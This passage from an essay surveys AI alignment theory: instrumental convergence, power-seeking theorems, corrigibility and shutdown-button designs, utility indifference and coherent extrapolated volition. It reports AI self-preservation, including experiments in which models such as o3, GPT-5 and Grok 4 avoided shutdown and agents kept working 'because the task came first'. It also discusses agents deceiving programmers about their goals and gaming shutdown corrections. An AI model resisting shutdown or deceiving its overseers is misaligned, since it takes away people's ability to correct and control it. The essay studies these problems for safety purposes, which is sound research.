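Bostrom inferred that because certain things help with many goals, many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) objects that this inference combines claims that need separate support. Power may be useful for many goals, but agents may not pursue it, and those that do may not pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because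 he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may want power without destroying all its rivals, since it may give at least some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. This is a good reply to anyone who expects every AI to behave like the chess robot, which values only chess. It is weaker if an AI's concern for people is small compared with what it could gain, as with the AI that gave farmland half the value of factory land.

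Several writers have tried to prove a version of convergence mathematically, including Alexander Turner, Rohin Shah and others in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Turner and his colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and compared the possible ways of assigning rewards to the states an agent can reach.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can either shut itself down permanently or enter a room where it can stay in either of two places. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and a place in the room gets it in the other four. An agent that cares about the long run will therefore choose the room under twice as many assignments as shutdown.

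Thorstad replies that we cannot learn from such a count which rewards a real agent will have. Suppose he meets an old lady in the street and gives helping her a value of 1, robbing her −100, blackmailing her −150 and murdering her −500. A crime would have the highest value in 18 of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four acts. This does not mean that he was lucky to turn out honest, and adding more crimes to the list would not make him more likely to commit one.

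Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move among but never leave. If there are enough of these states, the same theorem implies that most reward assignments favor going to Dreamland, so designers could make agents harmless by offering it. A defender who replies that a sophisticated agent would see all these states as much the same gives up the counting of states that produced the result about shutdown. The objection leaves the theorem intact, but it shows that the theorem's implications for how agents behave depend heavily on how someone describes their choices.

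### What agents with random goals would choose

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow asked what an instrumentally rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found three tendencies: to leave less to chance, to keep its present desires and to prefer choices that leave it more options later. As an example of the first, an agent that can have A, B or a coin toss between them will never strictly prefer the toss, because the average of two utilities can't exceed the larger one. He found no similar tendency toward the other items on Bostrom's list, and thought his results supported Bostrom's fears only weakly. Getting rid of humans might even reduce an AI's options, since it would have fewer agents to deal with.

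*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the second tendency. It argues that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal to fail at. This is a reasonable point about what counts as irrational, but it is less reassuring about an AI that compares possible futures by its present utility function, because that AI makes the comparison while it still has the goal. It will see the change as a loss, as did the AI in Yudkowsky's example that blocked the removal of its third supergoal.

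Nate Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument depends on what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. Sharadin examines accounts based on probability and on fit, and doubts that they support a dangerous form of convergence.

Tarsney defends part of the original idea. He says an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes, and he considers expected-utility maximizers with randomly generated goals. Such an agent is more likely to choose an option that makes available everything another option does and more. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

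The agent may also take risks to gain power. Suppose its present position is worth 0.6 to it, a more powerful position is worth 0.9, and a failed attempt is worth 0. It should make the attempt if the chance of failure is less than one third.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to rank them by how much power they give an agent without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and the agent can either rule out one and leave the other nine equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives the agent's expected utility if a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0.

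| Option | Nine good outcomes, one bad | One good outcome, nine bad |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Make one outcome three times as likely | 0.92 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the option that rules out the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers the option that raises the chance of the good one. Ranking the two options by power can't predict both choices. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose unless we know more about how their goals arise.

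This problem largely disappears if an AI has a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome it likes with certainty. No utility function ranks anything above that, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An AI with many strong rivals would have less to gain and more to lose. An agent can also have great power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of people ordering pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the order until two of them want different things and refuse to give way.

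These results support Omohundro's warning for a capable AI that cares little about people and can easily gain a great deal of power. They don't show that an AI with an ordinary task will be like this by default, because designers don't choose goals at random.

Thorstad offers some evidence that present methods may give AI a better understanding of what people want. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research, explaining that its goal would be to save lives without causing needless harm. This shows that a model can supply values that an instruction leaves out. But the test measured the model's answer about an imaginary case, and an AI can understand an intention without acting on it.

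Thorstad also describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys, which learned to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He points out that this was a very simple system and that no known example comes close to the degree of error needed for a catastrophe. Tarsney is unsure whether it will be hard to reliably give AI the right goals, but he notes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent AI seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

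## What became harder to express: correction and unsettled values

If a programmer told the AI in Yudkowsky's 2001 design "that is not what I meant", its external reference semantics would lead it to conclude that its supergoal was probably wrong. An agent with a fixed utility function would learn only about the programmer from the same remark, and would normally try to block a change to that function. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, pointed out that such an agent may also have a reason to convince its programmers that it already has the goals they intended.

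### From repair to preservation

In the 2001 theory, an AI was supposed to avoid adopting the subgoal of preserving its current description of the supergoal. By late 2008, Yudkowsky had made preserving values a central requirement. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he wrote that a Friendly AI must never make a change to itself that might alter its values, and that this guarantee must hold through a billion successive changes. For the AI's values to have a 99 percent chance of surviving a billion changes, each change can have at most about a 1 in 100 billion chance of damaging them. Testing could not establish odds that low, which is why he had defined Friendliness in 2005 as something to prove.

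Yudkowsky expected that researchers with shallow insight would usually build an AI that improved itself haphazardly. Its values would drift until it was intelligent enough to guarantee its own improvements, and then freeze wherever they happened to be. Goertzel had worried in 2002 that small errors would build up over many rewrites. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI eventually stops making such errors but keeps the ones it has already made.

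The guarantee covers the standard the AI uses to search for actions, so it would preserve a mistaken standard as reliably as a good one. In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed doing most of the correcting at the start. The AI would work out what values humanity would settle on after reflection, instead of being given its programmers' values, and then write new code to replace itself.

Preservation and repair are compatible in principle, because an AI could preserve a procedure for finding its own mistakes. In 2004 Yudkowsky recalled that he had wanted a "correctable utility function" from early on, with a method of correction that would survive self-modification. But his 2008 list includes no role for a programmer who objects after the guarantee has taken effect.

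### The shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and their co-authors, including Yudkowsky, made such objections a research problem. They called an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. A corrigible AI lets them alter it or turn it off, does not deceive them, and repairs its safety equipment or reports when the equipment is broken. Any new machines it builds must behave the same way. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) added in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that people cannot safely hand this problem to an advanced AI, since an AI with a reason to deceive them could also deceive them about the solution.

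If an AI lost utility whenever it deceived anyone or blocked its off switch, it would look for ways to influence its programmers that the penalty's definition of deception did not cover. Soares and colleagues compared this obvious fix to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted a design in which the AI has no reason to resist correction.

As a small test case, "Corrigibility" (2015) tries to combine two utility functions. The agent should maximize U_N, its normal function, unless someone presses a shutdown button, and should then maximize U_S, which rewards shutting down. It is hard to decide how much shutting down should be worth. Suppose normal work is worth 10, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. The agent can lower this chance to 10 percent or raise it to 90 percent, but either change reduces the value of its normal work to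 9.

| Value of shutting down after a press | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent leaves the button alone only in the middle row, where shutting down is worth as much as working. This balance is easy to upset. For example, if the agent wins a lottery that raises the value of its normal work to 30, interfering to prevent a press becomes worth 27.1, while leaving the button alone is worth only 20.

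Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already suggested an approach. He imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of betrayal. A superintelligent AI would simply take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, so he looked for a way to make it indifferent. *Corrigibility*, which he co-wrote, tests a version of this idea. If someone presses the button, the agent's utility is U_S plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

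f(a) = E(U_N | no press, a) − E(U_S | press, a).

The correction makes pressing and not pressing the button equally good on average, no matter how the agent's prospects change, so the agent will not give up anything to influence the button. It will also shut down after a press, because nothing it does then affects f.

But the correction also removes any reason to keep the shutdown system working. Suppose the agent runs a construction site and writes the software for its heavy machinery. Making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take 1 unit of work. If they keep running after a press, U_S is −1,000.

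| | Value if nobody presses | U_S after a press | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines stop | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Machines keep running | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The correction repays the agent for the damage, so it saves itself the work and lets the machines run on.

The agent can also gain by having its own button pressed. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that watching the coin is worth 5 on average. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10, and the correction raises the pressed case to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. An agent that couldn't reach its button might do something destructive after every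 bad outcome so that people would press the button for it.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about actions might solve the problem of the arm, but that the problem of the machines was more fundamental. They found no solution and suggested that one might require abandoning utility maximization.

### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

Thornley, who had argued that agents can safely leave some options unranked, used this idea to design an agent that would not resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the theorem behind the design, which Thornley published in 2024. The theorem concerns an agent that can influence its shutdown button and cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome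 of running on, and will press the button itself if it prefers the outcome of shutting down.

An agent can be expected to leave the button alone only if it has no preference about whether the button is pressed. An indifferent agent meets this condition only while the two outcomes are exactly equal in value, as the lottery example shows. A preferential gap, which is a lack of preference without indifference, can survive a small improvement to one outcome, as in the example of the wedding album and the Fabergé egg. Thornley therefore wanted an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. It would prefer a productive day to a wasted one but have no preference between a day and a year.

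In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind to collect coins in small grid games, where pressing a button delays the end of the game. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths l:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l).

They measured usefulness by comparing the coins the agent collects in a game of each length with the most it could expect to collect in that time:

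Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (expected coins at length l ÷ best possible at length l).

The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. Thorstad objects that they perform worse as a result. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers two.

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the long game | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Chooses each length half the time | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

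If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and the other agent 100, and the loss has no upper limit as the number of coins increases. Cullen and colleagues acknowledged that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

The neutral agent also delays the end of the game half the time, which is not obedient behavior. It can do so because it loses no coins by delaying. Suppose that disabling an off switch took the time needed to collect one coin. The agent would then get none of the one coin in a short game, or one of the two in a long game, so its usefulness could not exceed 0.5. Training for usefulness therefore teaches the agent not to give up coins for extra time. Nobody knows whether this behavior would carry over from grid games to a system that manages a company.

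### Requests as evidence

Thorstad doubts the theorem shows that shutdown is as hard as people fear. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an AI could want to keep running until someone asked it to stop, because the request would be a sign that continuing might be disastrous.

Several proposals since 2015 build on the idea of an AI that is uncertain about its objective. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine tries to serve a person's objective without knowing what it is, and treats the person's behavior as evidence about it. This machine resembles the 2001 AI that took a programmer's disapproval as evidence against its supergoal. The main objection, which Soares and colleagues had raised against agents uncertain of their utility function, is that the rule for learning the objective stays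 fixed. An AI told to maximize the inner satisfaction of all humans may be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and will study the question, but it will still resist anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. Yudkowsky had meant causal validity semantics to cover this kind of mistake in the programmers' instructions.

Nobody has written down a utility function for recent language models, and their response to a request can depend heavily on its wording. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models mathematics problems, then announced that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and went on to further problems between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown lowered this rate to 2 percent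 for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Adding to the instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else lowered Grok 4's rate to 2 percent. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down.

In most of these cases, the models acted on a clearer statement of what people meant. But the task was harmless, and the models had little to lose by stopping. *ShutdownMod* (2026), on which Thornley also worked, uses more varied situations. It inserts a shutdown request into recordings of AI agents at work and lets the agent check that the request is genuine before deciding whether to stop. One reason agents gave for continuing was that the task came first.

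### What people would want if they knew more

Even a perfectly corrigible AI needs people who know what they want it to do. In June 2004, Yudkowsky denied that humans maximize expected utility. One of his examples was the choice between looking for the best option and settling for one that is good enough. A ranking of the options does not determine whether someone should look for the best one.

He also warned that if people had utility functions, an AI with the goal of satisfying them could alter people to be easier to satisfy. An AI that adopted those functions as its own would have no reason to do this. But humans have no such functions, so his proposal relied on what humankind would decide, including how to compare outcomes.

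The month before, in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Yudkowsky had described the conditions under which people would make these decisions. He wanted an AI to act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take A, but his "volition" is to have B. In another example, which illustrates the third condition, Fred plans to murder Steve out of hatred, but his volition does not include the murder because he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred.

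Yudkowsky named three things that make a volition hard to use. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when nobody can tell whether Fred will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is inconsistency, as when Fred would refuse the banana if he had it and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act where many people's volitions agree and few strongly disagree, and to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the volitions were too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down safely. He gave no formula for the three measures or for these rules.

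The programmers' first attempt did not have to be perfect, because humanity's volition could rewrite the procedure or replace the AI with something else. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it.

The procedure for extrapolating a person's volition can correct many mistakes, but only if it is already roughly right. Yudkowsky joked that a program could simulate replacing Fred with a potted plant, interpret the waving of its leaves, and label the result Fred's volition. That program would also use the plant's leaves to decide whether to change its method, so it couldn't recognize its mistake.

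### Hibbard's objections

In December 2005 Hibbard argued that the volitions might never converge. A prediction of the future is a range of possible futures with a probability for each, and there may be no single volition that fits them all. Yudkowsky had planned for this by having the AI stop. Hibbard pointed out that stopping one AI would not stop anyone else from building another, so the theory might have no effect on what happened.

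He also argued that extrapolation belongs in a theory of intelligence, because every intelligent mind predicts the future to pursue its values. This overlooks that a forecast of what Fred will do tomorrow can be checked against what he does, while nobody will ever observe what he would have wanted if he had known more and grown up differently. The programmers also have to decide which improvements to Fred count, and intelligence alone does not settle that.

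Hibbard thought the Institute was trying to compute a "final" volition in advance, whereas he wanted a superintelligence to keep interacting with people. Yudkowsky had allowed for later changes. But people still in contact with the AI can object to something it failed to predict, and Yudkowsky's scheme usually uses a prediction of what they would want in place of what they say.

Hibbard also raised an objection based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so he asked how the Institute could prove that an AI would keep its goals. The theorem does not rule out such a proof, but the Institute had not published enough about its plan for anyone to check whether one was possible.

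In 2008, Hanson raised a different objection. An AI designed to value whatever a fair process would choose, he said, still has a value that its programmers picked, and many people would see building it as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that someone who divides a pie fairly also acts on his own values, but differs from someone who takes the whole pie.

### Why self-determination is hard to maximize

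In the comments under *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky did not explain why self-determination is hard to describe in terms of expected utility. One reason is that a utility function scores outcomes, while self-determination depends on who brings them about. Suppose Fred is choosing between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City, and an AI predicts that he would be happier in Salt Lake City. If the AI counts only his happiness, it will get him there by whatever means work. If it also counts whether he made the choice himself, it can control what he hears about each city so that he chooses the one it prefers. Telling it not to influence him helps little, because an AI that can predict his reactions knows that its silence will influence him too.

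People also tend to treat respect for someone's choices as a limit on what they may do, not as a quantity to increase. An AI that tries to minimize the number of overridden decisions will override one person's decision if this prevents five others from being overridden. Its programmers could instead score every history in which it overrides someone below every history in which it doesn't. The AI would then do almost anything else, however harmful, to reduce even a slight risk of overriding someone by accident.

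Fred may have no preference until he decides. Yudkowsky's volition proposal would keep options open in such cases. An expected-utility maximizer has a reason to wait while it is unsure what Fred will choose, but once it is nearly certain, it gains almost nothing by waiting and could act on its prediction before he decides. Fred may still care about making the decision himself, even if everyone knows what it will be.

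### Can an AI reason about its final goal?

The philosopher Steve Petersen was more hopeful. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argued that an AI with a complicated goal would have to reason about what the goal was, and might become ethical by doing so. Even "maximize paperclips" is too vague to program directly, because it leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometers long, or clips in a world with no paper left. Programmers cannot settle every such question in advance, so the AI must learn its final goal.

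It seems that an AI can't have a good reason to revise its own goal, a problem Petersen traces to Hume. If the AI revises its goal to meet some standard, then meeting that standard was its real goal all along. If it has no standard, the revision is arbitrary. Bostrom had discussed an AI that averages over many possible utility functions, weighting each by how likely it is to be the right one, but programmers would still have to define "right". Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. The AI would look for the version of its goal that fits best with its beliefs and other aims, much as people do when they work out what they really want from life.

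Petersen then argued that coherence extends beyond a single mind. A mind that plans ahead has to cooperate with its future selves. Software can copy and divide itself, so it will find no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, or between a past self and its designers. A paperclip AI would therefore consider why its designers wanted paperclips, and make useful ones. Since there is also no sharp line between its designers and everybody else, it would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals. Petersen thought this was close to ethical reasoning and to Yudkowsky's volition proposal.

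Petersen raised two objections to his own argument. First, a mind can be coherent and horrible, like the philosopher Allan Gibbard's imagined Caligula, who consistently tries to maximize suffering. Second, a goal might be simple enough that an AI would not need to learn it, if programmers could specify a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size. Such an AI would be as dangerous as Bostrom feared. Petersen put the probability that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. His argument has about six main steps, and if six steps were independent and each 82 percent likely, their combined probability would be roughly this figure.

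The step from the AI to its designers looks weaker. An AI can understand that its designers had their own reasons for giving it a goal, and it can be coherent without adopting those reasons. A daughter who takes over her father's shop can know that he opened it to impress a rival without wanting to impress the rival herself.

### Exposed or created?

A defender of utility functions can say that they only exposed these difficulties, and for correction the history largely supports this. Yudkowsky recalled in 2004 that when he first took the problem seriously, at about twenty, he saw that an expected-utility maximizer with a constant function would not let anyone tamper with it. "I knew the math, but I didn't know the standard names," he wrote. His memory may have tidied the story, but "Creating Friendly AI" makes the same point with its example of an AI that is certain of three supergoals and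 blocks the removal of one. The later notation also made it possible to test a repair. Making an agent indifferent to its off switch sounds sensible in English, and someone has to write down the correction and do the subtraction to see that the agent has a reason to leave the machines running.

The defence is less convincing for unsettled values. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes, and Fred cannot yet compare Detroit with Salt Lake City. Thornley's design became possible only because he gave up that assumption, so the formalism had ruled out a design that people might want. The 2001 theory was not much better, since its formula also gave every state of the world a single number. It left room for undecided people mainly in the parts that Yudkowsky had not worked out. Programmers who write a utility function for Fred have to assign a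 number to each city before he has made up his mind, and the function will not record which numbers they guessed.
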